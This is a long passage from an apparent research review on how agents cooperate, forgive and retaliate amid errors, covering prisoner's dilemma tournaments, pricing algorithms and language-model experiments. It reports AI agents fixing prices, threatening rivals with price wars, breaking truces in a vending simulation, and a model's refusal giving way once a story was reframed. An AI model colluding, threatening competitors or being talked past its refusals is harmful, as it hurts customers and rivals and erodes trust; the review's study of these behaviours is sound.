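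The probability has an upper limit, because a forgiving player is worth exploiting. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains *T* − *R*, the difference between the temptation payoff of 5 and the reward of 3 for mutual cooperation. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − *g* and then loses *R* − *S*, the difference between 3 and the exploited player's 0. A partner who always defects gets *T* whenever it is forgiven and the punishment payoff *P*, which is 1, the rest of the time. Neither plan beats steady cooperation as long as

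*g* ≤ min(1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

This limit assumes a patient partner and very rare errors. Frequent errors weaken the link between what a player does and how the other player responds, so the threat of punishment deters less and a player can safely forgive less often. The limit falls to about 29% when 5% of moves go wrong and to about 16% when 15% do.

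Contrite tit for tat accepts punishment for its own mistakes. Both players keep track of each other's standing, which is good unless a player has defected without provocation. After A defects by mistake, A is in bad standing and B is provoked. In the next round, B defects without losing its good standing, and A cooperates without taking offence. Both are then in good standing and resume cooperation. The mistake leads to a single retaliation, and the two players earn equal payoffs over the two rounds.

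The method works only if the players agree on who is in bad standing. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, found that it fails after a perception error. Suppose A wrongly sees B defect. A defects in reply and considers this justified. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it treats A's defection as unprovoked and retaliates, which A also sees as unprovoked. They then take turns defecting, as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would, but each has a record in which the other is always the aggressor. In the codebase case, an agent that realised it had deleted the wrong folder could accept a brief lockout, but an agent falsely accused of deleting one would have no reason to be contrite.

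Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, regardless of who was to blame. If A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. Recovering from a misread move takes one round longer, because the player who misread it doesn't defect until the next round.

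Win-stay, lose-shift can be exploited because it cooperates after every round of mutual defection. A player who always defects against it earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, while the victim averages half a point. The defector's average of 3 is the same as steady cooperation would bring, but the 5 comes first, so constant defection is the better choice for a player who values earlier points even slightly more than later ones.

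| Strategy, playing a copy of itself | After an execution error | After a perception error | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Alternating defections until the next error | Alternating defections until the next error | Nobody, beyond a single defection |
| Generous tit for tat (*g* = 1/3) | Two retaliations on average | Two defections on average | Occasional defectors, if *g* is above the limit |
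| Contrite tit for tat | One retaliation | Alternating defections until the next error | Nobody, beyond a single defection |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | One defection, then one round of mutual defection | Constant defectors |

Boerlijst and colleagues also devised a strategy, Prudent Pavlov, with different rules for standing, and proved it immune to both kinds of error. But any strategy based on standing needs information that simpler strategies don't need. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) lists social standing as public information that contrite tit for tat needs.

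### Tournaments with errors

A repair that works well between two copies of the same program may not work as well among different programs. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) tested the repairs among the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament. Each move had a 1% chance of turning into its opposite. Matches lasted 151 moves on average, and the reported scores are averages over 20 repetitions.

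A generous tit for tat that forgave 10% of defections scored higher than all 63 original programs. Contrite tit for tat scored higher than all but five of them. Win-stay, lose-shift ranked below 55 of them, and a generous version of it ranked below 48. When Wu and Axelrod varied the error rate from 0.1% to 10%, generous and contrite tit for tat did well throughout, with the contrite version slightly ahead at error rates above 1%.

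Wu and Axelrod then simulated evolution among the 63 programs and four new ones, starting with equal shares of each. In each generation, a program's share of the population depended on its score in the previous generation. Generous tit for tat did well early on and then faded. Contrite tit for tat led by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000. Both versions of win-stay, lose-shift had fallen below one in a million of the population by generation 100.

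The reversal makes sense because generosity can correct either player's error, while contrition can correct only the contrite player's own. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player makes an error against a contrite one, the two take turns defecting until another error ends the cycle. This puts contrite players at a disadvantage among programs that weren't designed to handle errors. Once most programs can correct their own errors, a player no longer needs to forgive others' errors, and forgiveness only adds to the risk of exploitation. Wu and Axelrod included only execution errors, however. If players had misread moves, each misreading would have started a cycle of retaliation in the winning population.

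Knight and colleagues also ran the original field with 1% errors but without the repaired strategies. The programs' overall rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat. Borufsen's program, which could escape the alternating defections that errors set off, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

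Tit for tat stands out less in larger tournaments. Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 272 programs and no errors, and tit for tat did not finish in the top 16. Computers had trained most of the leading programs by trial and error.

### Accident or intention

Generous tit for tat forgives the same share of defections whoever commits them. A more careful player would estimate how likely each defection was to be an accident.

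Suppose A believes that B means to cooperate in a share *p* of rounds, and that any move comes out as its opposite with probability *e*. When A sees a defection, the chance that B meant to cooperate is

*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)).

If A believes there is a 90% chance that B means to cooperate in any round (*p* = 0.90), and 5% of B's moves come out as the opposite of what B intended (*e* = 0.05), then in 1,000 rounds A should expect B to mean to cooperate in 900. Of those 900 moves, 45 come out as defections. B means to defect in the other 100 rounds, and 95 of those moves come out as defections. A therefore sees 140 defections, of which 45, or 32%, are accidents. A should read a defection as deliberate, even though it thinks B usually means to cooperate. If *p* is 0.97, accidents make up 63% of the defections, and A should read the same defection as an accident.

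The dividing line is at *p* = 1 − *e*, where A's trust equals the reliability of the moves. Cutting the error rate therefore makes the remaining errors look more deliberate. With *p* still at 0.97 but errors in only 1% of moves, the chance that a defection was an accident drops from 63% to 25%. An agent that works with very reliable tools needs to trust its partners more before it can excuse a rare failure.

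B can also exploit this kind of trust. If A excuses every defection that is probably an accident, B can occasionally defect on purpose, as long as A's estimate of *p* stays above the threshold. In Green and Porter's model, cartel members prevent this by starting price wars even when they know that cheating did not cause the fall in price.

*The Complexity of Cooperation* describes a game Axelrod ran in 1988 at a conference on relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. An American and a Soviet security specialist played nine rounds in which each move had a one-in-six chance of error. The American defected six times, five of them on purpose. Her opponent attributed most of these to error because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. She had counted on that, and won by 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had played contrite tit for tat,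 they would have scored 27 and 22.

A program can use a partner's record to tell an accident from a change in strategy. One program, DBS, models the rules the other player seems to follow. When a move breaks a rule that has held so far, DBS treats it as an accident at first and changes its model only if the departures continue. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen fields. In about 1,150 of these, moves went wrong at rates of up to 10%. DBS had the best record in those tournaments, with a median rank of first, but no strategy did well in every type of tournament.

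### When both agents infer intent

DBS mostly played against opponents with fixed rules. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied matches between two players that both infer intent.

Their agent treats the intended moves as hidden and the visible moves as noisy evidence of them. It knows the true error rate. After each round it updates its belief about what the other player meant, using a more general form of the formula above. From these beliefs it gradually learns how the other player responds to each outcome. It then plans several rounds ahead, choosing actions partly for their payoff and partly for what they would reveal. Mahadew and Shock compared it with an agent that learns and plans in the same way but takes every move as intended and cannot represent a slip.

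Each agent played against a copy of itself, against tit for tat, and against win-stay, lose-shift. Error rates ranged from zero to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and every condition had 30 runs of 5,000 rounds.

Inferring intent helped agents that played copies of themselves at an error rate of 5%. In shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, two inferring agents both cooperated in 82% of rounds and earned 2.80 points each, compared with 64% and 2.66 points for two agents that took moves at face value. At 10%, the two kinds of agent performed about equally in the main experiment. At 15%, cooperation collapsed between the inferring agents but declined gradually between the others.

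| Error rate | Highest possible rate of mutual cooperation | Rate between two inferring agents | Trust they had learned by round 500 | Trust needed to excuse one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.954 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.907 | 0.90 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.761 | 0.85 |

The highest possible rate is below 1 because some moves go wrong even when both players always mean to cooperate. Trust is an agent's estimate of how likely its partner is to mean to cooperate again after a round in which both did. At 5% and 10%, trust was only just high enough for the agent to excuse a defection, and at 15% it fell well short.

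Cooperation collapsed because the agents became less likely to intend it, not because they couldn't tell accidents from attacks. They judged five rounds together and, at all three error rates, could excuse up to two defections. Even at a 15% error rate, a partner that always meant to cooperate would stay within that limit 97% of the time. But by the agents' own estimates, the chance that a partner would intend to cooperate five times in a row fell from 79% at the lowest of these error rates to 26% at the highest.

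The process can start when A happens to see several accidental defections and wrongly concludes that B has probably turned hostile. A then defects deliberately. B correctly infers that A means harm and retaliates, and A correctly infers the same about B. Both agents learn from these rounds to trust each other less, so the next accident more easily sets off another exchange. Because neither agent misreads anything after the first step, better inference from then on would only make each surer of the other's hostility.

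Tit for tat breaks this loop because it has no beliefs that an accident could distort. It answers one defection with one defection, and cooperates again once the inferring agent does. Mahadew and Shock found no collapse against it, and they report that agents that infer intent had a steady advantage until the two kinds of agent converged at a 25% error rate. The advantage looks small. In the shorter runs, with the chosen settings, the inferring agents scored 2.78 points and the others 2.77 when 5% of moves went wrong, and both scored 2.57 at 10%.

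Both kinds of agent stopped cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift at every error rate above zero, but their scores stayed high because they had learned to exploit it, earning 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. The inferring agent scored slightly less because its trust delayed the switch to defection.

A much simpler way to limit retaliation than inferring intent is to forgive a fixed share of defections. With the agents' standard starting beliefs, two inferring agents averaged 2.84, 2.69 and 2.11 points a round at error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Two generous tit-for-tat players who forgave 15% of defections would average 2.74, 2.59 and 2.49, and cooperating would still be a partner's best reply at all three error rates. The inferring agents did about a tenth of a point better at the two lower error rates but almost four tenths worse at 15%. At that rate, even two ordinary tit-for-tat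 players would do better than the inferring agents, averaging 2.25.

However, the collapse depended heavily on what the agents expected at the start. When Mahadew and Shock gave them initial beliefs that favoured reciprocity, the rate of mutual cooperation at 15% errors was 0.71, almost the highest possible at that error rate, and each agent earned 2.81 points. When the initial beliefs favoured defection, the rate of mutual cooperation was 0.14. The payoffs, errors and method of reasoning were the same in both cases, so the initial beliefs alone determined whether the pair settled into cooperation or retaliation.

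The speed of learning also mattered. The chosen agents revised their picture of the other player every 50 rounds. In the shorter runs with 5% errors, otherwise identical agents that revised it every 5 rounds cooperated with each other only 16% of the time, because they mistook brief runs of bad luck for a change in the partner's behaviour.

Mahadew and Shock acknowledge that the comparison favours their agent, because only it knows the true error rate. Each agent also assumes that its partner's strategy stays fixed, which is false when the partner is learning too. An agent that discounted old evidence might recover from a feud more easily. The benefit largely disappeared in the stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the reason for a partner's defection matters less.

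### From coded strategies to language models

Because researchers know the exact rule behind every move of a coded strategy, they can trace a feud back to the error that began it. They can also compare coded strategies with the behavior of agents whose rules nobody wrote down. For example, a researcher could insert one false defection into a game between two language-model agents that are cooperating steadily. Endlessly alternating defections would suggest something like tit for tat, a single retaliation would suggest contrition, and permanent defection would suggest the grim trigger.

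The errors in tournaments are less realistic, because they occur at random, at a constant rate, and independently of one another. A language-model agent with a wrong file path in its instructions may delete the wrong folder every time it runs. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that its partner means to cooperate, and independent errors affect 5% of moves. A first defection then has a 63% chance of being an accident. A second defection in a row cuts that to 8%, assuming the partner's intention is the same in both rounds. An agent that reasoned this way about the repeated deletions would be confident that its partner was defecting on purpose, when the cause was a single bug. Two copies of the same model may also misread the same log in the same way, and a tournament with independent errors would not reveal this.

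Rankings carry over least, because they depend on the opponents and the payoffs. Glynatsi and colleagues found that programs do best when they cooperate about as often as their opponents do, and nobody knows which opponents a deployed agent will face. Its payoffs will also differ from the tournaments' 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) cites an older experiment with seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differed only in their payoffs, in which cooperation ranged from 27% to 77%.

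Language models also lack the fixed rules that DBS relies on to recognise an accident. The same model may forgive a defection under one description of the game and punish it under another, so a partner cannot treat every departure from its past behaviour as an accident. In some laboratory games, however, the model writes its strategy as code and the program plays, so the rules are fixed and a researcher can read when the program will forgive.

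## Market experiments: pricing agents that punish price cuts

Two sellers who would both profit from high prices face much the same choice as the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Economists have run several experiments in one simulated market, where a unit costs 1 to make. Two sellers who looked no further than the current round would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both businesses would charge 1.92. If those were the only two prices, the sellers would earn roughly these profits per round:

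| | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **A charges 1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

Charging 1.47 always pays more within a single round, so rational sellers can collude on 1.92 only under the threat of a price war.

Markets are useful for studying retaliation because prices can change by a little or a lot, which lets researchers measure how hard an agent punishes and for how long. But high prices alone don't prove retaliation, since sellers may just be bad at pricing. It therefore matters whether the researchers in each experiment observed retaliation, inferred it from what the agents wrote, or assumed it.

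### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put pairs of learning programs into this market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs of prices. For each pair, the program keeps an estimate of what each of its 15 options would earn in the long run, which makes 3,375 estimates. After every round it updates one of them:

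new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new pair of prices)

In the main experiment the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to test the result. All its choices are random at first, 67% are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% are random after a million. The programs had no built-in information about demand, rivals or punishment.

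A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues then calculated the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Full competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the average was 0.85.

To find out what kept profits so high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let both play on. If both had settled on 1.78, the other program dropped its price in the next round by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the original cut had been. The program that had made the cut also charged a low price in that round, though it was no longer forced to. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut cost the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit, and such cuts failed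 to raise its profit in more than 95% of cases.

Here the researchers observed retaliation directly. After a small price cut, both programs set prices below the reduced price, which a drift back to normal would not explain.

The pattern looks more like win-stay, lose-shift, in which both players defect after a slip and then both cooperate again, than like tit for tat. The grim trigger, in which a player permanently stops cooperating after one defection, never appeared. Calvano and colleagues attribute its absence to the random choices made during training, which work like execution errors. They argue that two programs using the grim trigger would soon have been stuck in a price war, so only strategies that could restart cooperation did well.

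### When sellers cannot see each other's choices

In that market each program saw exactly what its rival had charged. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) removes this information by adapting Green and Porter's model of a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. Two programs choose how much to produce. The price equals the level of demand, which is 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus their total output. Competing firms would produce 100 units each, and members of a perfect cartel would produce 75 each. Each program remembers only the last price, not its own output.

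A low price is then ambiguous. The price is 140 if both programs produce 75 and demand is weak, but also if one of them produces 95 and demand is strong.

The programs still reached a profit gain of 76%, and they still punished deviations. When the researchers forced one program to expand its output, the other expanded too, and both then gradually cut back. The learned strategies, which the researchers could read in full, call for the same response when weak demand has caused the low price. The programs therefore start price wars even when neither has cheated, for the same reason as Green and Porter's firms.

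In Green and Porter's model, firms count the rounds until a price war ends. The programs can't do this because they remember only one round. Instead, they learned to produce more the lower the last price had been. The first round of punishment is the harshest. As it eases, the price recovers a little, which makes the next round's punishment milder, and so on until both programs are back at their old output.

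The researchers also separated the effect of hidden outputs from that of random demand:

| What each program could see | Profit gain, fixed demand | Profit gain, random demand |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs in the last round | 84% | 80% |
| Only the last price | 90% | 76% |

With fixed demand, the programs can work out total output from the price, so nothing important is hidden. With random demand, they lost about 4 points when they could see outputs and 13 when they couldn't. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring. With larger shocks, which moved demand between 250 and 350, the programs reached 72% with hidden outputs and 84% with visible ones. They also became less sensitive to price falls. Over the higher range of prices, a fall hardly changed their output, and only a large drop set off a price war.

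Both programs saw the same price, however, so this was public monitoring. The experiment did not test private monitoring, a harder case that is closer to the situation of two agents that notice different things in a shared codebase.

### Strategy or unfinished learning

Programs that have not finished learning can also set high prices. Calvano and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Such programs cannot punish rivals, so their high profits must have come from a failure to find the best strategy.

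Two checks count against this explanation for the pricing programs. First, the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices alone could account for a gain of up to 12%. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. Second, the researchers calculated each program's best possible reply to the other's final strategy. In about half the sessions both programs were already playing it, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their profit by not doing so. The learning process did have a small effect on the results, since the profit gain rose slightly again at discount factors below 0.35, where theory says it should keep falling.

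The objection that learning takes too long is harder to answer. At the midpoint of the settings the researchers tried, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at five minutes a round. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) states in its abstract that the programs collude if they have enough time to complete their learning. Later researchers cite *Artificial Collusion*, a 2022 critique by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, among other works, for the view that firms would not use such programs because they train slowly and competitors could easily exploit them.

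Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested how useful such training would be by giving trained programs new partners. The profit gain fell at once from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. So training helps, but the programs had mostly learned how to cooperate with one particular partner. In a market with changing competitors, even the faster second round of learning might take too long.

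### Language models and the fear of price wars

Language models need no such training period because they have already learned about business from their training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 previous rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation or reveal that the competitor was a program.

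The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions, but they were clearly higher with the first, and total profits there came close to those of a monopoly. In a later test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the first version of the instructions, the average price was 1.79. The profit gain was 43% on Calvano and colleagues' measure, about half of what the Q-learning programs achieved, but after 300 rounds instead of hundreds of thousands.

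To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the plans that the GPT-4 agents had written. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such sentences were rare and what a model writes may not drive its choices, the researchers also tested whether changing the notes changed the prices. They reset the runs to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose a price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the original notes cannot explain both changes, because they went in opposite directions.

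The agents therefore raise their prices when their plans mention the risk of a price war. There is less evidence that the rival would actually start one. Fish and colleagues measured how prices moved together after the first 100 rounds. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and roughly half of that reduction carried over to the round after. The researchers interpret this as mild reward and punishment that fades over time.

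Punishment this mild would not deter a seller who worked out the consequences. A seller who cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.82 for one round earns about 38.0 in that round instead of 33.7, according to the market's demand formula. If the rival then responds as the measured averages suggest, its price falls by a total of about 0.02 over all later rounds. This costs the first seller about 1.0, so the cut is profitable. The agents could still punish rare, deep cuts harshly, because an average can hide such responses. But when Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Its rival lowered its price too, but not enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

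Another test suggests that something other than a calculated threat held prices up. The researchers took the instructions that mentioned undercutting and added that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should make a rational seller care less about future punishment. Yet the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. But the instructions did not say how much less to value later profit, so even a rational seller might have changed its prices little.

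Fish and colleagues could reset a run to any point, but they changed the agents' notes and not the rival's prices. Forcing the rival to cut its price would have tested more directly whether the agents retaliate. There is good evidence that their agents anticipated retaliation, but the retaliation itself is inferred from average price movements.

In one set of runs, total demand shifted at random from round to round, and prices still stayed above the competitive level. The shocks were a third the size of the smaller shocks that Calvano and colleagues used in their version of this market. The agents could also see each other's prices, so an agent whose profit fell could check at once whether its rival was responsible. The experiment shows that language models can keep prices high when profits are noisy, but not how they respond when they cannot tell whether a competitor caused a drop in profit.

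### Price floors, threats and broken truces

Fish and colleagues' agents could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic tried a similar game with and without a private channel for messages. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With the channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had agreed on explicit price floors. Without the channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

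The price floors are direct evidence of an agreement, but the penny-matching could have two explanations. Always matching the lowest price is a kind of threat, since a rival who undercuts the agent wins customers only until the next update. But agents that run on the same model and face the same costs may also arrive at the same price independently, just as they independently chose the same names for their branches of code. Anthropic does not report what happened when an agent broke a price floor or undercut the listings, so any role for punishment in this game is an assumption.

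AI agents have explicitly threatened competitors over price cuts in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and the agents can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors, but still agreed to one scheme and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they went below the agreed prices. In one message, it told a competitor that it and a partner had far deeper reserves and that the competitor would "bleed out first".

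The model used the prospect of punishment to hold a cartel together, which researchers could only infer in the earlier experiments. The quoted messages don't establish that it would have carried out the threat, since it might have found a price war too expensive.

Agents in the Arena also broke their agreements. In a later round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Across all runs, Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT and one by Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol finished that later round first, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000.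 One round is weak evidence of whether breaking deals is profitable, but the threat of retaliation clearly did not always deter the agents. The simulation also ends on a known date, so no agent can punish a price cut made on the last day.

Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

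A model might be more or less willing to collude if its customers were real. The Vending-Bench instructions tell an agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation. In one case the model went ahead with a cartel after reasoning that the simulation's rules allowed it, and in another it declined because collusion was "probably against the rules".

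### More sellers and private costs

Most of the careful measurements come from markets with two sellers. When Calvano and colleagues added a third Q-learning program, the profit gain fell from 85% to 64%, and with a fourth it fell to 56%. Punishments became longer and generally harsher. Part of the decline in profit gain occurred because each additional seller multiplies the number of situations a program has to learn about. A competitor that entered and left at random disrupted coordination more. The profit gain dropped below 60%, punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Anthropic's experiments with groups of up to eight agents suggest that language models can coordinate in larger markets when they can talk, but Anthropic gives no comparable profit figures.

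The sellers were also unusually alike. Calvano and colleagues paired programs of the same type, and suspected that this made coordination easier. Fish and colleagues varied the instructions but ran both sellers on the same model. The reports of broken agreements come from the Arena, which mixes models from different companies. The mix may not be why agreements broke, since the Arena differs from the other experiments in many other ways.

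Demand was also simple, and in the main experiments every seller had the same, unchanging costs. In a real market, a seller might innocently lower its price because its supplier has become cheaper. Its rival sees the cut but not the reason, and has to decide whether to start a price war. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that they had not tested lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand, and that collusion might be harder to sustain when price cuts are hard to interpret. Neither Fish and colleagues' experiment nor Anthropic's game includes such changes. If they did, a language model would have to judge a rival's intent from an act it had seen correctly, as the agent with the missing folder did.

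## Laboratory games: how language models cooperate, retaliate and forgive

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a convenient test of how a language model treats a partner that lets it down. There are only two moves, both players know the payoffs, and the record is usually exact, so a player has no innocent reason for defecting, as a seller might for cutting its price.

In the standard design, a prompt gives the model the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model chooses one move. A program then adds both players' moves to the history and prompts the model again. Researchers can see every move but not the strategy behind it.

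Early experiments of this kind gave conflicting results. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 kept defecting after a single defection by its partner, as the grim trigger strategy does. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and tended to forgive partners that defected in less than about 30% of rounds.

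Alternatively, researchers can have the model write a whole strategy in advance, which a program then plays. They can read the strategy, run it for a thousand rounds and insert errors, but the model cannot reconsider during the game.

### Strategies written as code

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. A plain prompt explained the game, a self-critique prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and a story prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation before mentioning any game. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each combination of attitude and prompt, and GPT-4o turned them all into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

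The neutral and cooperative strategies behaved similarly. Most cooperated first and then played something close to tit for tat, while the aggressive strategies typically defected first. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about hiding findings from a fellow scientist, but it stopped refusing when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

The table shows the average points per round when two strategies with the same attitude met:

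| Model and prompt | Cooperative, no errors | Cooperative, 10% errors | Aggressive, no errors | Aggressive, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.00 | 2.62 | 1.81 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.95 |
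| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 | 1.64 | 2.19 |

With these errors, two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 points, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies scored between these averages. Claude's scored lower than tit for tat with two of the three prompts. A score of 2.07 is about what a pair would earn if both players meant to cooperate in half the rounds and both meant to defect in the rest.

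This may be because Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, while GPT-4o's did not. A single accidental defection puts one player 5 points ahead, and a rule based on that gap can misclassify the accident as exploitation. With the story prompt, Claude wrote strategies that were much more robust to errors but scored lower when there were none.

Willis and colleagues then had players with different attitudes compete in populations of 12. In each generation, every player played every other, and a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. Each run ended when only one attitude was left, and the researchers did 100 runs per condition. If scores had made no difference, aggressive players would have taken over in 33% of runs when they started as four of the 12 players, and in 67% when they started as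 eight.

Without errors, aggressive players usually did worse than that. When a population started with four of them, they took over in 13–19% of runs with GPT-4o's strategies, depending on the prompt. With Claude's strategies, they took over in 4% of runs with the plain prompt and 16% with self-critique. They took over most often, in 66% of runs, when the population started with eight aggressive players using GPT-4o's plain-prompt strategies.

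The payoffs explain why the starting point mattered so much there. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive strategy earned 1.81 points and a cooperative one earned 1.55. Against a cooperative opponent, the aggressive strategy earned 2.09 and the cooperative one earned 3.00. Matching the opponent's attitude earned more in both cases, so a mostly aggressive population and a mostly cooperative one could both last.

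Errors generally made aggressive takeovers more common. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies now won about 60% of runs from eight places with every prompt, and Claude's aggressive self-critique strategies won 37% from four places, up from 16%. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, since a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. But with errors, aggressive strategies never scored higher than the other attitudes against any type of opponent. A simpler explanation is that errors narrowed the gaps between the scores, which left more to chance and moved most results towards 33% and 67%, the rates expected by chance from four and eight places. If so, errors weakened the selection against aggressive strategies without giving them an advantage.

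### Retaliating, trusting and forgiving models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the standard design in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, running seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a short reason for each. In six tournaments, an OpenAI model and a Google model played among ten coded strategies, including tit for tat and the grim trigger. The seventh matched three language models with one another, a random player and a program that inferred its opponent's strategy from its moves. Each tournament had five phases, and high-scoring strategies gained copies from one phase to the next.

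The prompt stated that the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. These chances correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. At 0.25, the threat of punishment cannot sustain steady cooperation. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and then 2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and then 96%.

So something other than the threat of punishment kept GPT-4o mini cooperating. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end and cooperated anyway because doing so "could foster trust". GPT-4o mini died out after two phases of that tournament, and only Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection survived to the end.

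The seventh tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, shows how the three models reacted to a defection:

| Share of moves in which the model cooperated | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both cooperated | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| After only the other defected | 63% | 47% | 9% |
| After only the model defected | 65% | 32% | 16% |
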